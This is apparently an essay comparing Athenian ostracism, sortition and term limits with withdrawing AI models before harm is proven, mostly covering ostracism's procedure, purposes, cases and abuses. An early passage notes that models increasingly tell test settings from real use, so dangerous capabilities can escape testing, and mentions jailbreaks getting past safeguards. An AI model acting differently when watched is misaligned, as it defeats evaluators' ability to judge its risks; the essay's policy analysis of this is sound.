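# Ostracism, Sortition and Term Limits as Guides to Withdrawing AI Models Without Proof of Wrongdoing

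## What does it mean to remove an AI model before wrongdoing is proven?

Removal without proof means sidelining a person or an AI model for being powerful or risky, without a finding of wrongdoing. Several political institutions have worked this way, the best known being ostracism in ancient Athens, the choice of officials by lot, and term limits. Governments and AI companies now face a similar choice about whether to withdraw an AI model before anyone has shown that it caused harm. Few if any writers have compared the old institutions with the new problem at length, so any parallel given here without a named author is an inference from the history, not a published finding.

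The question arises because a capable model may be dangerous before it has harmed anyone. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a regulator who waits for proof may be waiting for the outbreak. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts prepared for governments, calls this general problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed in the meantime. In 2025, several developers faced a version of this dilemma and released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. A clean test result does not settle the matter either, since models now more often distinguish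 test settings from real use, and a dangerous capability can go undetected in testing.

In *Ostracism*, the historian Cartledge describes a vote in which Athenians each wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery, an ostrakon. The man named most often had to leave for ten years, but he kept his citizenship and property. Sortition is the choice of officials by lot, and a term limit ends a person's time in office after a fixed period, however well they have served. Aristotle, in *Politics*, counted both sortition and limits on tenure among the marks of a democracy. He wrote that democracies filled offices by lot unless they needed experience and skill, kept terms short, and barred people from holding the same office twice, or allowed it only rarely.

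Ostracism removes one individual, so somebody has to judge that he, more than anyone else, should go. Sortition keeps people from gaining office through influence, but it removes nobody. The Greek city of Heraea adopted it because men who solicited votes had been winning its elections, according to a passage of Aristotle in an article by The Historian's Hut (2024). A term limit removes every officeholder on schedule, whether able or corrupt, so nobody has to judge them individually.

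### How a model reaches its users

An AI model is a trained computer program, such as a particular version of Claude or GPT, that takes an input (a question, a document, an image) and produces an output. Engineers train it by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units and using an automatic procedure to adjust the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. They do not write its behaviour line by line. The stored numbers that record the connection strengths are the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights is comparatively easy, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

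Most users of the leading models never hold the weights. The developer, the company or group that trains a model and decides whether to offer it, keeps them on computers that it owns or rents. Users send requests to those computers over the internet, either from an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The computers run the model and send back only the answer. The developer can therefore end the service by refusing requests, without changing anything on users' machines.

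Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot shut it off for everyone. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which makes casual misuse meaningfully harder. But people who have already stored the weights, or posted them elsewhere, can go on using and sharing them, so Bengio and colleagues treat an open-weight release as irreversible. Theft of a closed model's weights would create much the same situation, possibly with a more capable model.

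### Forms of removal

A developer can take a model away in several ways, and they differ mainly in how easily it could bring the model back.

| Form | What happens | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | The developer announces that it will retire the model on a later date. Until then the model still works. | Yes, by dropping or moving the date. |
| Retirement | The model's service comes to its planned end, usually because a newer model replaces it. | Yes, as long as the weights survive. |
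| Withdrawal, or recall | The developer takes the model out of service because of a risk. | Yes, as long as the weights survive and no legal order stands in the way. |
| Suspension | The developer withdraws the model but means the withdrawal to be temporary. | Yes, and it expects to. |
| Deletion of weights | The developer destroys every copy it holds. | No. It would have to train a new model. |

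Retirement and withdrawal look alike to users, because requests to the model fail in both cases, but they differ in the reason and in how much warning customers get. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its published schedule, *Model deprecations*. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, promises at least six months for its generally available ones, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". A retirement under that exception resembles a withdrawal. A company can choose a retirement date to suit its customers, but it may not have time to give notice when it withdraws a model because of a risk.

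Retiring a model also does not have to mean destroying it. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A model in either position is more like an exile with a right of return than a dead man, although nothing obliges the company to bring it back.

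In Article 3 of the EU AI Act, "recall" covers returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, while "withdrawal" means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Elsewhere, people use the two words more or less interchangeably for taking a model out of service because of a risk.

### Grounds for removal

The grounds for removing a person or a model fall into three groups: proven misconduct, evidence of risk, and power or capability as such.

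Proven misconduct is the familiar ground for removal, and some hold that it is the only proper one. The French liberal Benjamin Constant, in a passage that appears in the journal article *Pruning of the People*, maintained that nobody may exile a citizen unless a regular court has convicted him under a law that sets exile as the penalty. This standard applies only loosely to AI, since no court tries a model. The nearest equivalent is a documented harm or a documented breach of the rules by the developer. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an event that causes such harm, meaning a malfunction or other incident that leads, for example, to a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

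Evidence of risk concerns harm that may still happen. The EU and Bengio and colleagues both define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a remote chance of a catastrophe can count for as much as a likely nuisance. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a recommendation from the voluntary AI guidance of NIST, the US standards agency. It recommends that development and deployment stop until the developer can manage the risks if severe harms are occurring, significant harms are imminent, or catastrophic risks are merely "present". Of these conditions, only severe harms that are already occurring would supply proof in Constant's sense. Under the same guidance, organisations should also be ready to deactivate systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with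 their intended use. This standard is more cautious about withdrawal because the failure must appear first.

Evidence of risk varies widely in strength. A test that fails to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than a jailbreak, which demonstrates that someone can get past a model's safeguards. Stronger still is a demonstration that the person could then do something they could not have done otherwise. People who agree that risk is enough reason to withdraw a model can still disagree about which of these kinds of evidence should suffice.

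Removal based on power or capability alone does not require predicting a particular harm. In a passage quoted in *Pruning of the People*, Aristotle wrote that democracies ostracised men who seemed to "predominate too much" through wealth, the number of their friends or some other political influence. On this account, it did not matter what such a man had done or was planning. According to the same article, however, the political theorist Josiah Ober thinks the vote directed citizens' attention to what the city could expect to gain or lose by expelling someone, which would place ostracism closer to removal based on evidence of risk.

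The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Like predominance in Athens, this status is relative, so a model can meet the definition one year and fall short of it later, without any change in its weights, because newer models are more capable. The definition does not by itself make capability a reason for removal.

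Evidence of risk is easy to confuse with capability, since a dangerous capability is itself evidence of risk. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would allow the model to return to use. If a government suspended a model because of a weak safeguard, repairing the safeguard should end the suspension. If the government acted because it thought no company should offer anything so powerful, the repair would make no difference.

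### Who or what is the target

A removal can target the model, its developer, or some of its users. Taking the model offline stops all of its harmless uses along with the harmful ones. Barring a developer from offering models also covers models it has not yet built, but leaves equally capable models from other companies in service. Cutting off certain users is the narrowest measure, and it works only where somebody controls access. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can close a user's account, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no way to cut a user off.

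The target of an action should depend on the reason for it. A flaw that appears no matter who uses the model is a reason to act against the model, misuse by a few identifiable people is a reason to act against those people, and hiding test results is a reason to act against the developer. In practice, these targets can be hard to separate. A US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two models, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both for all its customers.

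### The two errors

Anyone who decides without proof may remove something harmless or leave something dangerous in place. Statisticians call the first error a false positive and the second a false negative.

Removing a harmless model forces its users to move to another one and check that their software still works, and researchers lose a model they may have been studying. These disruptions occur even in a planned retirement with months of warning. Withdrawing a model that is dangerous by any ordinary standard can be a subtler version of the same error if its marginal risk is low. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as the amount by which releasing a model raises danger above what existing models and other technologies already pose. When that amount is close to zero, withdrawing the model on its own causes the same disruption and improves safety little.

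The opposite error, keeping a harmful system in use, can go on for years. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) recounts how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, with dual nationality among its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The program was far simpler than today's general-purpose models, but the aftermath is unusually well documented. Switching the program off did not undo the harm. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

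Wrongly keeping a model in service is easier to detect than wrongly removing one. Harm from a model left in service may eventually come to light, as it did in the Netherlands. When a model is removed early, neither its defenders nor the officials who removed it can show what it would have done. Even knowing that would not always settle whether the officials were right. Suppose that ten models each have a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and a regulator withdraws all ten. On average, nine of them would have done no harm, but withdrawing all ten may still have been right if the catastrophe is bad enough.

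When a rule removes models for their power alone, removing a harmless one may be a loss, but it is not a mistake in applying the rule. A term limit that ends the career of an excellent official still works as intended, because the people who wrote it accepted that loss in advance. The same would hold for a rule that took every model above some level of capability out of service, though critics could object that the loss was too great.

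For a given quality of evidence, requiring stronger proof means removing fewer harmless models but leaving more dangerous ones running. How much proof to require depends on how bad each outcome would be. Removing a harmless model does less harm if the removal is a short suspension that keeps the weights intact, because the developer can restore the model once better evidence arrives. Releasing a model's weights openly can't be undone, so a government that wants to act on risk has to do most of it before the release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

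## How did Athenian ostracism work, and what was it for?

Before Athens was a democracy, its leading families fought each other for control, and the winners drove out the losers, often a whole faction at a time and with no date of return. The exiles looked for allies abroad, fought their way back and expelled their enemies in turn. Peisistratus interrupted this cycle in 546 BC by making himself tyrant, which in Greek meant a man who had seized sole power outside the law. His son Hippias ruled more harshly, and in 510, after lobbying by exiled Athenians, a Spartan army expelled him. Two aristocrats, Isagoras and Cleisthenes, then competed for control. When Cleisthenes won over the common people, Isagoras called in the Spartan king, who expelled 700 families, according to the *Athenian Constitution*, a work attributed to Aristotle but probably written by one of his pupils. The people besieged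 the Spartans on the Acropolis until they left, and then recalled the exiles. In 508/7 BC Cleisthenes began the reforms that made Athens a democracy. He divided the citizens among ten new tribes, set up a Council of Five Hundred and, on the usual view, introduced the law on ostracism, which the Athenians first used twenty years later.

### The procedure

A leading politician in Athens might hold no office. His power came from his ability to win votes in the Assembly, a mass meeting where adult male citizens could vote directly on each proposal. Citizens therefore could not get rid of him by electing somebody else, as modern voters can. To end his influence, they had to keep him away from the Assembly, and ostracism did this by sending him out of the country.

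Once a year, in winter, the officials in charge of the Assembly asked the citizens whether they wanted to hold an ostracism. The *Athenian Constitution* lists this question as routine business for the sixth of the ten prytanies, the periods that made up the official year, alongside complaints against professional accusers. The citizens voted by show of hands, without speeches or proposed names, and a simple majority decided.

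If the Athenians agreed to hold an ostracism, they voted on whom to remove about two months later, in the eighth prytany, as Barbato (2021) notes in *'For Themistocles of Phrearrhioi, on Account of Honour'*. Kuokkanen points out in *Ostracism, Inner Change and the Dynamics of Reintegration in Classical Athens* that there were still no charges and no nominated candidates. In principle, then, any citizen was at risk. People had those two months to argue informally about who should go. They did not all agree, and archaeologists have found ostraka naming more than 130 different men.

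The fullest description of the voting comes from Philochorus, an Athenian historian of the third century BC, in a fragment that California State University, Northridge, publishes in translation. Officials fenced off the Agora, the city's main square, and left ten entrances, one for each tribe. Each voter brought his own ostrakon and handed it in with the writing face down, while the nine archons (the chief magistrates) and the Council supervised. Keeping the writing face down gave voters some secrecy, though a man who could not write had to tell somebody else which name he wanted. A vote still counted if the voter added an insult or a complaint, as some did. The officials then sorted the ostraka by name, and the man with the most had to leave, even without a majority. The Athenians could ostracise only one man a year.

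An ostracized man had ten days to settle his affairs before his ten years away began. Philochorus says the Athenians later shortened the term to five years, but most modern historians doubt this. The exile remained a citizen and kept the income from his property, but he could not attend the Assembly or go to court while he was away. His family could stay behind, and the classicist David Mirhady has pointed out that this gave the Athenians some control over him, because his relatives and land were within their reach. From 481/0 BC they also restricted where he could live, and a man who broke the rule permanently lost his citizen rights. The law set the boundary at two capes, Geraestus and Scyllaeum, but the sources conflict over whether he had to stay inside or outside it.

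### The dispute over 6,000 votes

Ancient writers connect the number 6,000 with the second vote but disagree about what it referred to. Plutarch, writing some five centuries after the last ostracism, reports in *Life of Aristides* that the archons first counted all the ostraka and declared the vote void if there were fewer than 6,000. Philochorus says that the man with the most votes had to have at least 6,000 against him. Pollux, a later scholar, agrees with Philochorus.

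Suppose 7,000 citizens vote, and 3,000 name one man, 2,500 a second and 1,500 a third. Under Plutarch's rule the first man leaves, although most voters named someone else. Nobody leaves under Philochorus's rule, which would require a level of agreement that the Athenians can rarely have reached. Most modern historians follow Plutarch.

The historian Marek Węcowski rejects both versions in a 2022 book. He thinks that the second vote had no minimum. In his view, the philosopher Theophrastus knew of a 6,000-vote rule for certain Assembly decisions in his own day and wrongly assumed that the older law had the same rule, and later writers repeated the mistake in two forms. Węcowski thinks the first vote, in the Assembly, probably did need a high turnout, according to a review of the book for Classics for All, a British charity. He also finds no recorded case of an ostracism that failed for lack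 of votes. Another review, *Athenian ostracism and its original purpose* (*Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, 2023), finds the theory too elaborate, because it discards both surviving versions in favour of a speculative chain of copying. The reviewer concedes that far more than 6,000 people could have voted in the Agora, which had more room than the Assembly's usual meeting place. If turnout was normally that high, Plutarch's minimum would rarely have made a difference, so the lack of recorded failures fits either theory.

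### A guard against tyrants

Ancient writers largely agree that ostracism was not a punishment for a crime. Pollux wrote that a man went into exile because he was a burden on the state, not because a court had convicted him. Ancient writers agree less about what ostracism was for, and modern historians have added several theories.

The oldest explanation is that ostracism protected the democracy from would-be tyrants. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, the Athenians passed the law as a precaution against men in high office, because Peisistratus had been a popular leader and a general before he made himself tyrant. Cleisthenes particularly wanted to remove Hipparchus, a relative of Peisistratus, and Hipparchus was the first man ostracised. For three years the voters ostracised friends of the tyrants, and then anyone else who seemed too powerful.

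If Cleisthenes wanted Hipparchus gone in 508/7, it is odd that nobody used the law against him until 488/7. The German historian Beloch remarked that people do not forge such a weapon and then let it rust for twenty years. Some scholars date the law itself to 488/7, relying on a fragment of the historian Androtion that appears to put it there.

Kagan (1961), in *The Origin and Purposes of Ostracism*, offered a different solution, arguing that the law worked as a threat and did not have to be used. Cleisthenes expected a Spartan attack and needed the support of the ordinary Athenians who had backed the tyrants, so he could not risk destroying their party. But a law that allowed the exile of one man let him threaten its leader, Hipparchus, who chose to cooperate. As evidence, Kagan points out that the two parties followed similar foreign policies over the next two decades and that Hipparchus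 became archon in 496, which Kagan takes to be his reward. The theory explains the delay in using the law well, but no ancient source mentions a bargain, and the two men could have formed an alliance without a threat.

Critics also object that Athens did not need ostracism to prevent tyranny because it already had laws against it, with much harsher penalties. But a law against attempting tyranny is of little use against a man who has not yet attempted it, and a precaution has to deal with such a man. Barbato adds that no surviving source from the fifth century BC, when the Athenians held ostracisms, explicitly connects ostracism with tyranny. Cartledge objects on more practical grounds that such a cumbersome procedure would not have stopped a determined usurper. Anyone planning a coup would have had at least two months' warning.

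### A choice between policies

Cartledge prefers to see ostracism as a way out of deadlock when two leaders and their programmes had nearly equal support. The historians Martin Ostwald and Antony Andrewes held much the same view. Their best evidence comes from the 480s, when Athens was divided over how to deal with Persia. Themistocles wanted to build a large fleet, Aristides opposed him, and the voters ostracised Aristides. Ostwald doubted that the naval policy could have gone ahead while such a strong opponent kept challenging it.

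The classicist Sara Forsdyke objects that the Assembly already existed to settle questions of policy. It did, but its decisions held only until somebody raised the question again, and a leader who lost one week could return with the same proposal the next. Removing him gave the winning policy time to work. Kuokkanen repeats the historian L. G. H. Hall's objection that ostracism, which the Athenians could start only once a year, would have been a poor way to resolve a sudden crisis. It was better suited to a long-running quarrel, and the argument over Persia lasted for years.

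### A mild replacement for mass exile

Forsdyke (2009), in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy*, argues that ostracism was primarily symbolic and that the Athenians understood it through their earlier experience of exile. Rival aristocrats had expelled hundreds of families at once, with no time limit. Under the new law, the people as a whole decided, and they removed one man for a fixed time and let him keep his property. Each year the Assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism, and even a vote against it reminded the aristocrats that the people now controlled the power to exile. On this view, that reminder mattered more than which man was exiled.

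The contrast with the 700 families is the strongest evidence for this theory, and it doesn't require guessing motives. Barbato replies that the theory depends on Cleisthenes having written the law, which some historians dispute, and that the evidence for some of the aristocratic conflicts behind particular ostracisms is poor.

The economist George Tridimas explains why an aristocrat would accept a law that might one day exile him. He compares what a leader could expect from fighting with what he could expect from democratic politics. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader has an income of 100 and values power at another 100. If he fights, he has an even chance of winning, the fighting destroys a fifth of everything, and he loses all he has if beaten. His expected return is half of 160, or 80, which falls to 70 after he pays 10 for the fight.

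Now suppose he competes for votes instead, again at a cost of 10. He has an even chance of winning over the Assembly and a one-in-ten chance of being ostracised, which would cost him a fifth of his income. Power is then worth 45 to him on average (100 × 0.5 × 0.9). His expected income is 98, because he loses 20 one time in ten. After campaign costs he has 133, nearly twice what he could expect from fighting. Most of the difference comes from keeping his income when he loses, so ostracism was acceptable partly because it was mild. Tridimas thinks that Cleisthenes, who was popular at the time and had been in exile himself, would have found the choice easy. Tridimas acknowledges that it is extreme to assume a beaten leader loses everything. A leader with a better army or less talent for speaking could also reach the opposite answer.

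### A forecast of harm, or a judgment of character

Josiah Ober's view is that voters were weighing what the city would gain or lose by a man's departure. This fits the procedure well, because a vote without charges or defence speeches was badly suited to deciding whether a man had done wrong. Ober allows that citizens would have looked at a man's past, but as a guide to what he would do next.

The comments on the ostraka make it less clear that voters were trying to predict public harm. Archaeologists have found roughly 10,500 ostraka in the Agora and the Kerameikos, the potters' quarter. Few have comments, and those mostly complain about what a man had done or what he was like. Voters accused Megacles, an aristocrat, of loving money and breeding horses, and two objected to his new hairstyle. Others called the man they named a traitor or hinted at incest. Some of these remarks could be implied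 predictions, since long hair may have suggested a wish to be tyrant, but jokes about a man's sex life are harder to read that way.

Barbato thinks that honour explains the whole range of complaints. He distinguishes horizontal honour, the respect due to every citizen as an equal, from vertical honour, the special respect a person earns by outstanding achievement. A man could offend by claiming too much vertical honour, as Themistocles did when he kept reminding people of his services. One voter condemned him on an ostrakon "on account of honour". A man could also behave so shamefully that he fell below the standard expected of any citizen. The historian Thucydides wrote that the voters removed Hyperbolus, the last man they ostracised, because he was a disgrace to the city and not because they feared his power. Many scholars take this to mean that the case was a misuse of the law, but Barbato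 thinks such disgrace was one of the two normal reasons for ostracism.

He finds further support in the 6,000-vote minimum. Only two other Athenian procedures needed that many votes, granting citizenship to a foreigner and restoring rights to a citizen who had lost them, and both concerned a person's standing in the community. This argument fails if Węcowski is right that ostracism had no such minimum. Honour is also a very broad category, and an explanation that covers treason, boasting, adultery and racehorses fits the evidence partly because it rules out so little.

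Plutarch, more cynically, thought the Athenians envied famous men and called their envy a fear of tyranny. In his best-known story, a voter who cannot write fails to recognise Aristides and asks him to put the name Aristides on his ostrakon, because he is tired of hearing Aristides called "the Just". Cartledge thinks the story is probably false. Plutarch still saw some good in ostracism, because it satisfied people's resentment with nothing worse than exile.

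### Reforming the exile

*Pruning of the People* disputes all accounts that focus on the expulsion. It argues that the Athenians expected the exile to return a better citizen, and that arguing in public and voting together strengthened democratic feeling among those who stayed. Kuokkanen also thinks the isolation was meant to change the exile inwardly. Both point to the time limit, which would make little sense if the aim were to remove someone permanently. Several exiles did return early and hold important posts.

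The other evidence is less direct. The poet Hesiod describes gods who break an oath and must live apart from the other gods for years, and Plato's *Laws* prescribes temporary exile for people who kill in anger. The politician Andocides told an Athenian court that exile had taught him self-control. But Hesiod's gods and Plato's killers had broken a rule, and Andocides had not been ostracised and had good reason to tell a jury that he had reformed. A man ostracised for being too popular would not have known what to correct. The early recalls also have a simpler explanation, at least in 481/0, when a Persian army was approaching and the Athenians needed experienced commanders.

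### Why voters might hold back

Historians count between nine and fifteen ostracisms in about ninety years, although the Assembly could have called a vote every year. Tridimas explains this restraint without assuming that the Athenians were especially moderate. In his model, one group of citizens decides whether to hold an ostracism, and a somewhat different group decides whom to remove. Perhaps 3,000 citizens attended an ordinary Assembly in the fifth century, while at least twice as many may have come to the second vote, some of them from distant farms.

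The model places each leader on a line from 0 to 1 according to his type, and each voter according to the type of leader he wants. A voter's dissatisfaction with a leader is the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance quadruples the dissatisfaction. Each vote has a decisive voter, whose choice determines the result.

Suppose leader A stands at 0.2, leader B at 0.6, and the decisive voter in the second vote at 0.5. The voter's distance is 0.3 from A and 0.1 from B, so his dissatisfaction is 0.09 with A and 0.01 with B, and he removes A. A decisive voter removes A if he stands above 0.4, the midpoint between the two leaders, and B if he stands below it.

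The decisive voter in the Assembly, who stands at 0.3, has the opposite preference. He is close to A and would like B to go, but he can see that an ostracism would remove A and leave him with B, at a dissatisfaction of 0.09. Without an ostracism, both leaders stay and each wins some of the time, which Tridimas treats as having a single leader somewhere between them. If they win equally often, that leader stands at 0.4 and the voter's dissatisfaction is 0.01, so he votes against holding an ostracism.

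In practice he would not know how the second vote would turn out. Suppose now that B wins three-quarters of the time, so that the combined leader stands at 0.5 and our voter's loss from keeping both is 0.04. His loss from an ostracism is 0.01 if B goes and 0.09 if A goes. He should support one only if he thinks B has a more than 62.5 per cent chance of being removed. A slightly better than even chance is not enough, because losing A would hurt him more than losing B would help him.

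Much of this caution comes from Tridimas's assumption that two rival leaders average out into a moderate government, so that removing either one nearly always pushes policy towards an extreme. That may be a fair description of two men who take turns at winning, but it doesn't fit the deadlock that Cartledge and Ostwald had in mind, where keeping both could mean that Athens neither built a fleet nor made peace. If deadlock did enough harm, the same voter would accept the gamble of removing one.

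The model also has difficulty explaining the fourth century BC. By then the Athenians paid citizens to attend the Assembly and required 6,000 for important votes, so the two groups of voters were probably much alike. If uncertainty about the second vote had been the main deterrent, the Athenians should have used ostracism more often, but they stopped using it altogether. Tridimas replies that a voter who can predict the result may still prefer to keep both leaders. This is consistent with his mathematics, but it means that the difference between the two votes explains less.

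### Why politicians might hold back

Węcowski attributes the restraint to the politicians. He compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An Athenian leader might want to push for an ostracism to remove a rival, but if every leader did so, all of them would live under the threat of exile. They would be safer if they all left the procedure alone and kept their quarrels from provoking the people to use it.

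Węcowski draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who showed how cooperation can last when the same players meet repeatedly, because an attack in one round invites retaliation in the next. The yearly question in the Assembly gave Athenian politicians such a series of rounds. If they failed to prevent a first vote, they still had two months before the second to look for a compromise. Węcowski concludes that Cleisthenes designed ostracism to work this way, and that its rare use is a sign of success. He accepts the 480s, with five ostracisms in six years, as an exception. He counts the decades after the last ostracism, when the law remained in force but unused, as part of its success.

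The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is flawed, because betrayal in a true prisoner's dilemma always benefits the individual. A politician who called for an ostracism might be ostracized himself, since he could not control which names people wrote. The greater that danger, the more restraint served each leader's own interest, and the less the leaders needed any understanding among themselves. *Pruning of the People* raises another difficulty, that politicians would have needed to see the procedure used a few times before they learned to avoid it. They had no such experience in the first twenty years, the period when their restraint most needs explaining.

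The rarity of ostracism is also weak evidence that it worked. A law that deters bad behaviour will seldom be used, but so will a law that voters find too risky or one that nobody cares about. To tell these apart, a historian would need to know what Athenian politicians would have done without the law, which can't be observed.

The reviewer in BMCR accepts much of Węcowski's account of the procedure but objects to inferring why Cleisthenes created ostracism from how it worked. Cleisthenes may simply have wanted to remove Isagoras or some other immediate threat. The threat passed, and twenty years later a new generation of politicians found a use for the law that he had not foreseen.

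## How well did ostracism work, how was it abused and what did it cost?

Nobody knows exactly how many men the Athenians ostracised. Forsdyke counts ten reasonably certain cases, all between 487 and 416 BC, while Mogens Herman Hansen puts the total at fifteen. According to the reviewer in BMCR, Węcowski lists twelve cases as practically certain and two more as probable. Kuokkanen gives a minimum of nine.

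| Man | Date of ostracism (BC) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hipparchus | 488/7 | The Athenians allowed him to return in 481/0. |
| Megacles | 487/6 | He won the chariot race at the Pythian Games in 486. The Athenians allowed him to return in 481/0 and probably ostracised him again in about 471. |
| A third friend of the tyrants, name unknown | 486/5 | The Athenians allowed him to return in 481/0. |
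| Xanthippus | 485/4 | He came back early and was a general in 479. |
| Aristides | about 483/2 | He came back early and was a general in 479. |
| Themistocles | about 471 | The Athenians convicted him of treason, and he died in the Persian Empire. |
| Cimon | 461 | He may have come back early, and reportedly made peace with Sparta in 450. |
| Thucydides, son of Melesias | probably 444/3 | His faction collapsed, and Pericles had no serious rival. |
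| Hyperbolus | 417 or 415 | He died on the island of Samos in 411. |

The Thucydides in this list was a politician, not the historian. The disputed cases include Damon, who taught Pericles, and Alcibiades the Elder, whom the Athenians may have ostracised once, twice or not at all.

Ostraka settle fewer of these disputes than one might expect, because each shows only that someone voted to exile a man, not that he was exiled. Węcowski thinks only one find, a deposit of 4,176 ostraka naming Megacles, is large enough to prove an ostracism by itself, and even that one is hard to date. Voters sometimes broke up a pot and wrote different names on the pieces, so pieces that fit together probably come from the same vote. Mattingly (1991), in *The Practice of Ostracism at Athens*, dated the Megacles ostraka to 486, along with pieces of the same pots that name Cimon and Themistocles. He doubted that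 Megacles was exiled twice, because the only written evidence for it is a remark in a fourth-century court speech. Węcowski prefers a date of about 471. Cimon's age favours the later date, since he was born around 508 and would have been only about 22 in 486, which is young to be attracting votes.

Written sources can also date the pottery. Sickinger (2017), in *New Ostraka from the Athenian Agora*, published a find of more than 150 ostraka naming five men. Many of the ostraka name Xanthippus. Historians can date his ostracism to 484, so Sickinger places the whole group in the mid-480s.

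Węcowski doubts that many ostracisms are missing from the written sources. The comic playwright Aristophanes, who mocked politicians constantly, seldom mentions ostracism in his surviving plays, and archaeologists have found no ostraka naming Cleon, the most notorious politician of the 420s. The usual counts all include five ostracisms in the 480s. After that, the Athenians held one every seven to thirteen years on average, depending on which total is right.

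### What followed the votes

The first three men ostracized were friends of the tyrants. Ostwald thought their ostracisms also settled whether Athens should resist Persia or accommodate it. The Persians had planned to restore the former tyrant Hippias when they landed at Marathon in 490. The Athenians needed three votes in three years to end the influence of his friends, so exiling one leader evidently did not disperse his followers.

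The exile of Aristides is the ostracism that most plausibly helped Athens. With him gone, the Athenians spent newly discovered silver on the warships Themistocles wanted, and in 480 BC the fleet helped defeat the Persians at Salamis. Themistocles might have won the argument even if Aristides had stayed.

It is harder to say what Cimon's exile achieved. Historians usually connect it with his opposition to Ephialtes, who had stripped an old aristocratic council of most of its powers. Barbato cites recent scholars who doubt that Ephialtes was so important or his reform so divisive. Plutarch also reports a simpler grievance. Cimon favoured Sparta, and the Athenians were furious because the Spartans had asked for their help against a revolt and then sent them home.

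The exile of Thucydides strengthened Pericles, who was already very powerful. Beneker (2004), in *The Theory and Practice of Ostracism in Plutarch's Lives*, shows that in Plutarch's account, Pericles waited until he was confident of popular support before risking an ostracism against his rival. After Thucydides left, the Athenians elected Pericles general for fifteen years in a row. If ostracism was meant to stop anyone from becoming too powerful, this vote worked against that purpose by removing Pericles' main opponent. Pericles never made himself a tyrant, but the vote would have made it easier for him to try.

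### Did ostracism prevent tyranny?

No tyrant seized Athens while the Athenians were using ostracism. The law may have prevented it, but Athens could easily have escaped tyranny even if the law did nothing. Suppose that without ostracism Athens had a one-in-fifty chance of falling to a tyrant in any year. Its chance of getting through the 71 years from 487 to 416 would still have been about 24 per cent (0.98 to the power of 71), and higher if tyranny was a rarer danger.

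Athens had other defences against tyranny, including treason trials and harsher laws. Its army had stopped the Persians from restoring Hippias three years before the first ostracism. If Cleisthenes wrote the ostracism law, he introduced it alongside his other reforms, and nobody can now separate its effect from theirs.

The events after the last ostracism don't clearly show how well the practice worked either. Oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411, only a few years after Hyperbolus left, and another group, known as the Thirty, took power in 404. Ostracism probably would not have stopped either coup, because it could remove only one man a year and both coups were the work of groups. Both also followed disasters in the war with Sparta. The Athenians restored their democracy in 403, and it then lasted about eighty years without an ostracism.

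In those years politicians attacked each other in court instead. Any citizen could prosecute someone who made an unconstitutional proposal, and a proposer convicted three times could no longer take part in politics. Hansen thinks the Athenians deliberately replaced ostracism with prosecutions, but Forsdyke doubts it. Either way, the courts could now end a political career after hearing a charge and a defence.

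*Pruning of the People* quotes the nineteenth-century historian George Grote, who argued that ostracism was indispensable to a young democracy. He thought it protected the constitution until leading men had learned to respect it, after which the city "both could and did stand without it". The long calm of the fourth century supports his view, but the coup of 411 counts against it, because the democracy was nearly a century old and some of its leading men still did not respect the constitution.

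Plutarch's accounts of individual politicians are better evidence that ostracism restrained people. He writes that the young Pericles, who was rich, well born and well connected, stayed out of politics for fear of ostracism and made his name as a soldier instead. Nicias avoided attention for a similar reason. Cimon gave away food and clothing and let people pick fruit in his orchards, and Beneker thinks this generosity protected him from the envy his wealth would normally have caused. But Plutarch was writing long afterwards, and Cimon had reason to be generous even without the threat of exile, because generosity won him support. The story about Pericles also suggests that the threat discouraged able men whether or not they were dangerous.

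Argos, Megara and a few other Greek cities probably had similar procedures, but little evidence of them survives, so the evidence comes mostly from one case, Athens. The Athenian record shows that a democracy could survive for a long time with ostracism, but not that ostracism was the reason it survived. The record is more useful for learning what can go wrong, because one well-documented failure is enough to prove that the failure is possible.

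### Signs of abuse

According to Dickinson College Commentaries, the more than 190 ostraka that excavators found in a well near the Acropolis in 1937 all named Themistocles, and most were the bases of drinking cups. *Ostrakon of Themistokles Neokleos*, the Athenian Agora Excavations' record of one of them, describes a black-glazed base about seven centimetres across. Mark Cartwright, writing for World History Encyclopedia, notes that only a few people wrote them all and asks whether rivals of Themistocles had handed out ostraka to fix the vote.

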